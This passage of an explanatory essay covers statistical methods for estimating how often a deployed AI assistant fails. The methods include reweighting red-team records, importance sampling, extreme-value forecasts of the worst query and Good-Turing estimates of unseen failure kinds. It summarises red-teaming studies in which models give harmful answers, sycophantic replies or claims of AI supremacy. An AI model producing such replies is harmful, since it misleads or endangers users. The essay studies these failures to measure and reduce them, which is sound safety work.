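The analyst already knows the first sum, so the only task is to predict the second:

estimated *T* = Σ_s *y*ᵢ + Σ_r *ŷ*ᵢ,

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted outcome of a unit nobody observed. Dividing by the number of units gives a rate.

Royall's example uses 32 American hospitals, which together discharged 3.1 patients per bed in June 1968. The assumed model is that discharges are, on average, proportional to beds, so it predicts about 1,240 discharges for a 400-bed hospital outside the sample. Royall cares whether one model fits both groups of hospitals, so he would not use the 3.1 if the remaining hospitals were in France, even if a random draw had happened to leave them out of the sample.

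Predicting the unobserved part of a total is safest when that part is small. *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling* (Valliant, 2022) describes a monthly US report on natural gas that surveys only about 220 large producers. They account for 85% to 90% of the gas in the 48 contiguous states, so even a poor model of the small producers could add only limited error to the total. By contrast, none of the red-team prompts are in the traffic, so the first sum is empty and the analyst has to predict all 10 million turns in the invented example.

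The simplest model assigns each kind of turn the failure rate the red team found for that kind. It predicts 290 failures per 100,000 turns, the same as the post-stratified estimate.

A prediction is valid only if the model holds in the population and selection doesn't distort it, as in Smith's conditions for ignoring how a sample was selected. Zhang shows that predictions for a group of turns can be unbiased even if the turns have different failure rates, as long as the model has the group's average right. In the example, the averages are wrong because the red team wrote harder questions than users do. The three rates fit the red team's data perfectly, so the error can't be detected from those data.

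### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

When records are grouped by more than a few features, many groups have too few records to give a usable failure rate. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, objects to the usual remedy of trimming the largest weights. He argues that the analyst should instead improve the unreliable estimate in each sparse group, because the weights reflect known group sizes. In the invented example, the count of nine million ordinary-use turns is correct, but the failure rate of zero for that group is unreliable because it comes from only a hundred prompts.

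*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* improves sparse estimates by borrowing information from similar groups. It has four steps:

1. Choose features recorded for both the test prompts and the traffic, and sort the traffic into groups, one for each combination of features.
2. Fit a regression that predicts failure from the features. A simple version is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + *a*[topic] + *b*[language], where *p* is the chance of failure. The model treats the topic effects as draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates from the data, and does the same for the languages. This pulls the effect of a topic with few prompts towards the average for all topics.
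3. Use the regression to predict the failure rate of every group, including groups with no prompts.
4. Multiply each predicted rate by the number of turns in the group, add up the results and divide by the total number of turns.

If there were no prompts about tax law in Polish, for example, the regression would predict the model's behavior on them from prompts about tax law in other languages and Polish prompts on other topics. This works if the effects of topic and language add up as the regression assumes. It would miss a failure that occurs only when tax law and Polish are combined.

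Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman (2015), cited by Valliant, ran the best-known test of the method, using polls on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the respondents but 47% of the electorate, and the unadjusted answers favoured Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers sorted voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and took the groups' sizes from exit polls. Their adjusted forecasts were in line with those of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

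This is an impressive result from a very unrepresentative sample, but red-team records lack two of the advantages the researchers had. First, a person's party and previous vote strongly predict how they will vote, so once the analyst adjusts for them, selection may cause little remaining bias. Second, the respondents were themselves potential voters and nobody had picked them for their answers, whereas red-team prompts come from people trying to make the system fail.

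For prompts, the features might be the topic, the language, the position of the turn in the conversation, whether the system used a tool, and a risk score from an automatic classifier. Ten topics, twelve languages, four positions, two tool settings and three levels of risk would make 2,880 groups, which is more than the number of prompts the red team has. The nearest equivalent to a previous vote might be whether an earlier version of the system fails on the same turn. A developer could find out by replaying the red team's prompts and a sample of traffic through the earlier version, but would need to grade the replies.

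Borrowing information can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the assumed model has the same effect as adding ten red-team prompts to each kind of turn, with a 2% failure rate. The estimated rate for ordinary use rises from zero to 0.2 failures in 110 prompts, or 0.18%. This adds about 16,000 predicted failures to a group that really has 900, and the overall estimate rises from 290 to about 450 per 100,000. When one group makes up 90% of the traffic and almost never fails, the overall estimate depends heavily on what is assumed about that group, and a hundred prompts are too few to correct that assumption much.

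### The dispute over assumed models

Morris Hansen, a statistician who led the move to make random sampling the standard for surveys, was wary of relying on models. Valliant, who worked for him, says Hansen's biggest fear about models was that people would stop using random samples. In 1983 Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping published a critique of inference that depends on a model. They described random sampling and the inference based on it as "widely accepted as the standard approach in sample surveys" (quoted in Rao, 2011, *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*).

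Their best-known argument was a simulation. According to Valliant, it showed that a small error in the model could cause an important bias, even though selection was ignorable and every sampled unit responded. The model may look adequate in the sample, but its confidence intervals contain the true value much less often than they should.

An invented version of Royall's hospitals shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital discharges 60 patients plus 3 per bed on average, with a standard deviation of 200 around that line. The analyst leaves out the constant and assumes that discharges are proportional to beds. Royall gives the resulting bias in the average as

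*a* × (*x̄* − *x̄*_s) / *x̄*_s,

where *a* is the omitted constant, *x̄* is the average number of beds in the population and *x̄*_s is the average in the sample. If the population averages 275 beds and the sample averages 400, the estimate will be about 19 patients too low, on a true average of 885. This is an error of only 2%, but it stays the same as the sample grows, while the interval gets narrower. The table assumes that the beds in the sample have a standard deviation of 200.

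| Hospitals in the sample | 95% intervals that contain the true average | Chance that a standard test detects the omitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 16% |
| 200 | 51% | 48% |
| 800 | 3% | 97% |

With 200 hospitals, the interval misses the true average about half the time, and the test misses the model's error about half the time. With 800, the test would almost certainly detect the error, so an analyst who checks the model would avoid this mistake. But a test for an omitted constant detects only that kind of error, and the analyst has to think of each test to run.

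Royall suggests guarding against this bias by choosing a *balanced sample*, one whose average number of beds matches the population's. The two averages in the formula are then equal and the bias disappears, whatever the constant. Balancing the average of the squared number of beds also protects against one kind of curve in the relationship. However, if the proportional model were exactly right, a balanced sample would be less precise than a sample of the largest hospitals. Royall thinks it is often worth giving up some precision for this protection. He also values random draws because they make it likely that a sample will be roughly balanced, including on features the model leaves out.

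Royall rejects the claim that the random draw is the only legitimate basis for inference. He objects that design-based theory averages over all the samples the investigator might have drawn, when the investigator has only one and can often see how it differs from the population. Valliant adds that a simple random sample can be so unbalanced that its confidence interval has the wrong coverage. As the sample grows, the resulting bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

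The same thing can happen with a random sample of traffic. A sample of 20,000 turns should contain about 100 attempts to get around refusals, but it could easily contain 120. Estimates from samples with 120 average about 52 failures per 100,000, when the true rate is 48. This error is small next to the standard error of 15.5, but an auditor who knows how many attempts the traffic contains has no reason to ignore it and can correct it by post-stratifying the sample.

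Royall seems right that an auditor should use what is known about the sample at hand, but his account also supports part of Hansen's case. He warns that a model can fail badly without any visible sign in the sample, and he calls some of the examples he and a colleague found "frightening". In those examples, the confidence intervals performed very poorly even though they used a method designed to tolerate errors in the model. The conditions that caused this were fairly common but hard to recognise.

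Little replies to a broader version of the objection, that all models are wrong and so all inference from them must be wrong too. He answers that the damage depends on how the model is wrong and how the sample was drawn. He also thinks it is a mistake to judge a method by the assumptions it states openly. In an informal survey of his department's PhD students, two thirds preferred a standard confidence interval based on a bell curve to an identical Bayesian interval, because the Bayesian one also required a prior distribution.

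Another of Little's examples has seven observations with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard 95% interval is 1 ± 0.925. If the investigator knows that the true standard deviation is 1.5, the right interval is 1 ± 1.11. The standard interval would still contain the true mean in 95% of repeated samples, but Little considers it the wrong inference for these seven observations because it ignores the known standard deviation. The same objection applies to the usual variance formula when a random sample of traffic happens to contain no failures from ordinary use.

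Little combines the two approaches by seeking inferences from Bayesian models that also have good design-based properties. For instance, a 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated random samples. Investigators can use such properties to choose between models because they know the sampling design and can simulate it. The earlier stratified sample included far more attempts to get round refusals than a simple random sample would. A model that ignored the kind of turn would therefore predict about 340 failures per 100,000. Repeated draws from the same design would show that this model is consistently wrong, whereas a model with a separate rate for each kind would be right on average.

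### When nobody drew the sample at random

Most of this dispute is about how to use a random sample, but red-team records are not a random sample. Hansen and his colleagues showed in a simulation that a slightly wrong model could give misleading results even when selection was ignorable. With red-team records, the model may be wrong and selection may also be informative.

The defences are also weaker without a random draw. An analyst can balance the red team's prompts on recorded features such as topic and language, but has no reason to expect balance on unrecorded ones such as difficulty. Little's criterion also loses its clear meaning, because there is no known design to repeat. An analyst could simulate an assumed selection process and check the intervals against it, but this check would be only as reliable as the assumption.

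Zhang also points out that a variable used in the model can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Suppose the analyst recorded which health questions are tricky but left this out of the model. Comparing the predicted share of tricky questions with their share in the traffic would then be a good check. But if trickiness is related to failure, the analyst should include it in the model and so lose that check. For kinds of turn that the data do not cover, Zhang says that predictions rest on subjective belief rather than empirical evidence.

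Royall sees the absence of a random sample as a reason to use models. He says that randomisation theory is poorly equipped to handle inference from non-random samples, and that models make the assumptions behind older methods explicit. Valliant likewise calls models unavoidable whenever people don't respond or a survey can't reach them. Neither argument shows that any particular model of red-team data is right. An analyst who has only red-team data can use a model to state precisely the assumption linking those data to production, whether it concerns individual prompts or how adversarial test scores relate to production rates. The analyst needs other data to test that assumption.

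Prediction models also have a practical drawback, because an auditor has to specify a separate one for each outcome, and a model that works for one outcome may fail for another. A random sample's weights are the same for every outcome, so the auditor can use one sample to estimate the rates of harassment, false medical claims and invented search results.

### Two chances to be right

An analyst can model both the outcomes and the selection. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* combines the two in one estimator. Let *m*(*x*) be the predicted failure rate for a turn with features *x*, and π(*x*) the estimated chance that such a turn enters the records. With selected records A and a random reference sample B, whose turn *i* represents *d*ᵢ turns of traffic, the estimate is

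(1/*N*) Σ_B *d*ᵢ *m*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ_A (*y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)) / π(*x*ᵢ).

The first term is the predicted failure rate in the traffic. The second corrects it by adding the prediction error estimated from the records.

The estimator is *doubly robust*: in large samples, it approaches the true value if either model is right. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero, so the second term is close to zero even when the weights are wrong. If the selection model is right, the weighted average error in the records matches the average error in the traffic, so the second term corrects for bad predictions.

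The tricky health questions are an example of the second case. The system fails only on these health questions, which make up half of the red team's health questions but only 5% of users'. An outcome model that ignores trickiness gives every health question a 2% chance of failure and predicts 19,000 failures. A selection model that accounts for trickiness gives each of the red team's 200 tricky questions a weight of 237.5 and each of its other health questions a weight of 4,512.5.

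The 200 tricky questions produced eight failures, four more than predicted, which adds 4 × 237.5 = 950 to the estimate. The other 200 produced none, four fewer than predicted, which subtracts 4 × 4,512.5 = 18,050. The corrected total is 1,900, the true number. If the outcome model accounts for trickiness and the weights ignore it, the total is also 1,900, because the predictions are right and the correction is zero.

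If both models ignore trickiness, the estimate stays at 19,000 because the predictions match the red team's average exactly, so the errors add up to zero and the correction is zero. "Doubly" refers to having two chances to choose the right formula, and both depend on having recorded the right features. The method still assumes ignorable selection and overlap. An analyst who lacks a feature needed to make selection ignorable will usually get both models wrong for the same reason.

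The simulations in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* also did not test the case in which both the outcome model and the selection model omitted an important feature. The estimator performed very well when only one model omitted it and when both models were right. When the selection model was wrong, however, the simplest variance formula understated the uncertainty, so the confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. An alternative formula did better, particularly when the features predicted the outcome well.

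Extreme weights can also make the second term unstable. Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022), in *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, avoid this by removing the weights from the final formula. They estimate each unit's chance of selection, include it as a feature in the outcome model, and predict the outcome of every unit in the population. They then use Royall's formula again, with known outcomes for the selected units and predictions for the rest. They apply the method to US crash-injury records from trauma centres, which tend to recruit severely injured people.

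This approach could suit a developer who has complete logs and wants to use flagged turns, because those turns are part of the traffic. It would help less if the features omitted severity or whatever else led to selection. Rafei and colleagues also assume that selection is ignorable. Replacing large weights with predictions makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't make that assumption more plausible.

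### Correcting predictions with a random sample

The correction becomes much more reliable if the records in the second term come from a random sample of traffic. The investigator then knows the inclusion probabilities and doesn't need a selection model. If *f*ₖ is the prediction for turn *k* and πₖ its inclusion probability, the *difference estimator* is

(1/*N*) Σ_traffic *f*ₖ + (1/*N*) Σ_sample (*y*ₖ − *f*ₖ) / πₖ.

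The average error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the traffic, so adding it to the predicted rate gives the true rate on average. This holds however poor the predictions are, provided the analyst makes them without looking at the sample's outcomes. Survey statisticians call this method *model-assisted* because the model affects the precision of the estimate but the random draw makes it valid. Valliant's formulas for model-based and model-assisted totals both add the sample's errors to the sum of the predictions for the whole population, but only the model-assisted formula first divides each error by the turn's inclusion probability. Without that division, the errors from 20,000 sampled turns would correct only the predictions for those turns and leave the other 9.98 million unchanged.

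*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, applies the same correction to predictions from machine-learning systems. The method is meant for cases where human labels are scarce and machine predictions are plentiful, and it can estimate regression coefficients and other quantities besides averages. When it is used to estimate a failure rate from a simple random sample, it is the same as the difference estimator.

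In the invented example, the predictions from the red team's rates average 290 failures per 100,000 turns. Suppose the auditor's random sample of 20,000 turns contains the expected 1,900 health questions and 100 attempts to get round refusals. The model predicts 38 failures in the first group and 20 in the second, 58 in all. If the grader finds 10, that is 48 fewer than predicted, an average error of −240 per 100,000, and the corrected estimate is 50 per 100,000. Over repeated samples, the correction averages −242 and the corrected estimate averages 48, the true rate.

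The random sample alone would have removed just as much bias, and the predictions made the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 17.7 per 100,000 instead of 15.5. The extra noise comes from the exaggerated rates. When a sample happens to contain 120 attempts to get round refusals, the extra 20 add four predicted failures but on average only 0.8 real ones. The correction is then too large, and the corrected estimate averages about 32.

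An auditor can limit this by multiplying every prediction by a constant λ. A λ of 1 gives the estimator above, and a λ of 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The best λ in the example is about 0.18, which makes sense because the red team's rates are five to ten times too high. The standard error then falls to 15.4. Knowing the true failure rate of each kind of turn would give the same standard error to one decimal place, because a turn's kind is only a weak predictor of whether it will fail.

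Zhang discusses another way to combine the two sources, which is to average the non-random estimate with the one from the random sample. This accepts some bias in return for less variance. If the non-random estimate is treated as fixed, the weight on it that minimises the expected squared error is

*V* / (*V* + *B*²),

where *V* is the variance of the random sample's estimate and *B* is the bias of the other. With a standard error of 15.5 and a bias of 242, the red team's estimate gets a weight of about 0.4%. If its bias were only 10 per 100,000, it would get 71%. The auditor has to estimate the bias from the same random sample, however, and a sample with a standard error of 15.5 cannot reliably distinguish a bias of 10 from none.

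Predictions for individual turns can be much more useful than rates for whole groups. Suppose the auditor runs the earlier automatic grader on all 10 million turns, and people label the random sample of 20,000 without error. The grader catches 90% of failures and passes 99.95% of harmless turns, so it flags 93 turns per 100,000. When the auditor uses the labeled sample to correct this rate, the result is 48 per 100,000 on average. The auditor doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity beforehand to make this correction.

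With λ at 1, the standard error is 16.5, slightly higher than without the grader, because more than half of the grader's flags are false alarms. With the best λ, about 0.46, the standard error falls to 11.8. A random sample would need about 34,000 human labels to match that. The auditor could choose λ using an earlier week's labels, and a poor choice would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

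The correction still depends on a few turns. The 20,000 labeled turns would contain about ten false alarms and, on average, one failure that the grader missed. In 38% of samples there would be no missed failures, and the labels would contain no evidence of the 480 that the grader missed in the week's traffic.

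## Estimating failures too rare for a random sample

The random sample of 20,000 turns was informative because the assistant in the invented example failed 4,800 times that week. Suppose a far more serious failure, such as detailed help with building a weapon, happened once in the 10 million turns. A random sample of a million turns would have a 90% chance of missing it. If the auditor found no such failures, the usual upper bound would still be about 30 a week.

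Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many more turns than finding one example. With *n* randomly drawn turns and a failure probability *p*, the relative standard error is about 1/√(*np*), so an auditor who wants a 10% relative error needs to find about 100 failures. That takes a million turns if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a billion turns, or a hundred weeks of traffic, if it is 1 in 10 million.

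### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of draws by using a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are more common. The investigator then weights each result to undo the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in the distribution of interest and *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then

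P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over draws from the proposal is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works the same way, but importance sampling can use newly generated cases as well as logged ones.

Suppose the failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the proposal makes every failing case 100 times more likely. About 100 of 10,000 draws will then be failures. Each counts as a hundredth of a failure, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to reach the same relative error.

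The saving is smaller if the proposal raises the chances of some failures much more than others. Suppose half of the failures are insults and half are false medical claims, and the proposal makes insults 199 times as likely but leaves false medical claims as rare as before. Failures are still 100 times as likely overall, but 10,000 draws have a 61% chance of containing no false medical claims, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. The method is still right on average, because samples that do contain them give estimates that are too high. If the proposal never produced false medical claims, the estimate would settle at half the true rate, and the investigator could not tell from the draws that it was wrong.

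Red-teaming also makes failures more common in the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the investigator can calculate the ratios *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). For ordinary red-team records, nobody knows *q*(*x*), the probability that a tester would write a particular prompt, or *p*(*x*), the probability that a user would type it. The density ratios used for reweighting estimate *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) from a few recorded features, which is why they failed when the red team's questions were harder than users' questions.

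Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center avoided this problem by defining the distribution of inputs themselves. They used three small language models and eight kinds of artificial text, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. Every *token* (a word or piece of a word) was drawn independently, so they could calculate the probability of any input. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model would choose a particular token as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

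Two importance-sampling methods, which favoured inputs that made the chosen token more likely, gave the best estimates. *Activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare events, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton think it is worth developing because it doesn't require anyone to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

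Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest events because its search finds no triggering input. The better of Wu and Hilton's two activation methods avoids this but tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know.

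Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event through a series of more likely steps. Eight steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the previous one, multiply to 1 in 100 million. Their method takes these steps among the model's internal values, using a fitted distribution, so a poor fit can bias the estimate. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest existing activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

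These experiments differ greatly from the conditions a deployed assistant faces. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that tokens in real text are not independent and that the failures people worry about usually involve more than one token. They suggest using a separate generative model to define more realistic inputs, but its output would still have to resemble what users type.

### Rare replies to a given query

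In those experiments the model always gave the same output for the same input, but a deployed model's replies to the same query usually vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a given query gets a harmful reply.

They first sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models and drew 10,000 replies per request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies, 74% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

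Some of these may be false alarms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model graders can be wrong, and a false alarm becomes likely when a grader checks 10,000 replies to each request.

To avoid drawing so many replies, they used an altered copy of each model as the proposal. The copy gives harmful replies more often but otherwise stays close to the original, and an automatic procedure chooses the version expected to give the most precise estimates. In the formula, *p*(*x*) is now the probability that the original model gives reply *x* to the query, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy does. An investigator with access to both models can calculate these probabilities, and therefore the weights, exactly.

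Angell and colleagues' method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, while a plain sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful reply. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, and it helped most when the unwanted replies were rarest.

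The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per query and excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful replies. A query with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would be excluded 37% of the time. Some reported estimates are far too small to check this way, such as 5 in a trillion for one question put to the model Phi-4.

Outside auditors often can't use the method because it requires the model's weights, but repeating the same prompt needs only ordinary access. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) uses repetition to estimate each prompt's failure probability. Broadwater treats the repeats as independent but cautions that they may be correlated, for example because of how the service runs the model. Correlation would make the margins of error too narrow.

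All these figures describe the chance of a bad reply to a query that somebody has already chosen. To get a failure rate, an investigator also needs to know how often users send each query:

failure rate = Σ P(query) × P(failure given the query).

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful reply. The rewrites often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's probability from about 1 in a million to 19%.

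Suppose a request fails one time in a million with its usual wording and one time in ten with another. If 1% of the users who make the request choose the second wording, it fails about once in 1,000 times. If only 0.01% do, it fails about once in 90,000 times. Deciding between these estimates requires knowing how often users choose each wording, which measuring the two failure rates more precisely would not reveal. Angell and colleagues say that a model of what users ask would be an extremely valuable extension of their work.

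A developer can draw turns at random from the traffic, so that the sample reflects the real distribution of queries, and estimate the chance of a bad reply for each. If every turn has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing, a small sample is enough to estimate the failure rate. But if one turn in 10 million always fails and the others never do, a small sample will almost certainly miss it, however accurately the developer measures the turns that were drawn.

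### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk from queries too rare to appear in the test. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries to a much larger deployment.

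The extrapolation relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let *p* be a query's elicitation probability and define its score as

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* for the worst query by the same factor.

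The table shows two invented tests, simplified to use two points instead of ten. In the first, the probability is 10⁻⁸ for the top 1 in 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking at that rate. The second test differs only in its result for the top 1 in 1,000.

| Queries at or above this level | First test | Second test |
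|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 20,000 |

A threefold difference in one measurement becomes an eightfold difference in the last forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set because they use only ten values. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds.

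In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Misuse forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

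This improves on looking at the test results alone, since a test of 900 queries may contain no failures. But a developer who gets a forecast of 1% would have to allow for a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and sometimes more.

Most of these forecasts also concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%.

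The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Their "deployments" were larger sets of the same machine-written queries. Even when the distribution is the same, a rare kind of query can behave differently from the rest. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that nearly always causes a failure, a test of 900 queries has only a 2% chance of including the phrase, but a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance. A line fitted to the other queries would not predict that failure.

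Angell and colleagues later tried a related forecast, using their estimates for whole harmful replies instead of one fixed sentence. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

They randomly divided the 7,725 rewritten requests into 30% for testing and 70% for the simulated deployment. Forecasts based on the test group closely matched the results in the simulated deployment. This supports using estimated risks, but it is an easy test of extrapolation because the deployment group was little more than twice as large as the test group, and rewrites of the same request could appear in both.

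Predicting the worst query is also different from predicting the failure rate. One very dangerous query among 90,000 adds at most 1.1 failures per 100,000 turns, while a small chance of failure on every query could add many more. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure, which reflects both kinds of risk but doesn't give the number of failures.

### Searching categories of queries

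A query that causes a failure may be so oddly worded that no user would send it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore look for whole categories of queries that tend to cause failures, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles.

The search has four steps:

1. A language model proposes a category in plain words.
2. A second model writes varied queries that belong to it.
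3. The model under test answers them, and a *reward model* scores how badly each answer violates a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour.
4. The average score for the category guides the choice of the next one.

The researchers were looking for surprising failures, so they also used a filter to identify queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. Across seven models and 12 principles, their two search algorithms consistently found categories of queries that produced worse behaviour than those found by a random search with the same number of queries. Some failures depended on a combination of features. For example, a question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

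The researchers trained the first two models on public collections of real queries such as WildChat, so the queries within a category should look like ones people would write. But the search favours categories with high scores, so how often it visits a category does not indicate how common that category is. Only the random search draws categories at their natural frequencies, and those are the frequencies in the public data rather than in the developer's own traffic.

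Estimating how many failures a category causes therefore requires its share of the traffic as well as its score. If the model fails on 30% of the queries in a category, the category causes 30 failures in a week of 10 million turns when it makes up 1 in 100,000 of them, and 3,000 when it makes up 1 in 1,000. The 30% may be too high until the investigator measures it again on new queries from the category, just as a success rate may be too high when it comes from red-team prompts that were kept because they worked. Even the new measurement may not match the failure rate on real traffic, because generated queries may differ from real ones.

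The developer could also use a classifier to find every logged turn in the category, then grade a random sample of the turns it finds. From the grades, the developer could estimate how many of those turns are failures, without assuming that the generated queries resemble real ones. The estimate would be a minimum for all traffic, since the model may fail in other categories too.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

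An investigator may also want to know how much is still undiscovered. The *Good–Turing estimator*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this for a random sample. Good's 1953 paper was about animal species, and Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, applies its formula to software testing:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *n*₁/*N*,

where *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of observations.

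This works because removing an observation from the sample leaves no others of its kind exactly when that kind was seen only once. This is true of *n*₁/*N* of the observations, so if all the observations come from the same random process, the next one should be of a new kind about as often.

Suppose the auditor's random sample of traffic contains 10 failures. Four are of one kind, and the other six are each of a different kind. The estimated chance that the next failure in the traffic will be of a new kind is 6 in 10. Unseen kinds would then account for about 30 of the estimated 50 failures per 100,000 turns. Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the estimate does apply to the traffic.

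Suppose that the red team's 308 failures include 12 kinds that appeared once. The same formula gives a 12/308, or 3.9%, chance that the *red team's* next failure will be of a new kind, provided the team keeps writing prompts in the same way. The red team found no failures in ordinary use. If the 900 failures in ordinary use are all of kinds that the team never saw, new kinds make up at least 19% of the failures in the traffic, nearly five times the estimate.

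The red team's methods can bias the estimate in either direction. If testers write many variations on a successful trick, *N* rises while *n*₁ stays the same, so the search looks more complete than it is. If the team keeps only one example of each kind of failure, every kind appears once and the formula gives 100%. The result also depends on how finely the investigator divides failures into kinds.

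Software testers have studied a similar problem in *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to use the Good–Turing estimator when a campaign has found no vulnerabilities. The tester counts the different paths that inputs take through the code, rather than crashes, and estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. Because a crash that nobody has seen should involve a new path, this estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. *STADS* (2018) describes a campaign in which the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

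The same bound would be hard to justify for a language model. An investigator could count topics or types of request instead of code paths, but the model may fail on a type of request it has handled correctly many times, so a lack of new types would not rule out new failures.

Adaptive testing can also bias estimates of the remaining risk. Many modern fuzzers, called *greybox* fuzzers, keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to reach more, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk, an error they call *adaptive bias*. An engineer who relies on these estimators might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

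Estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2026) found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the Good–Turing estimator substantially overestimates the remaining risk when testers apply it to the number of new code elements per input. An input that reaches 50 new elements adds 50 to this count, though it is only one discovery. A red team could make a similar mistake by counting every harmful reply in one conversation as a separate discovery.

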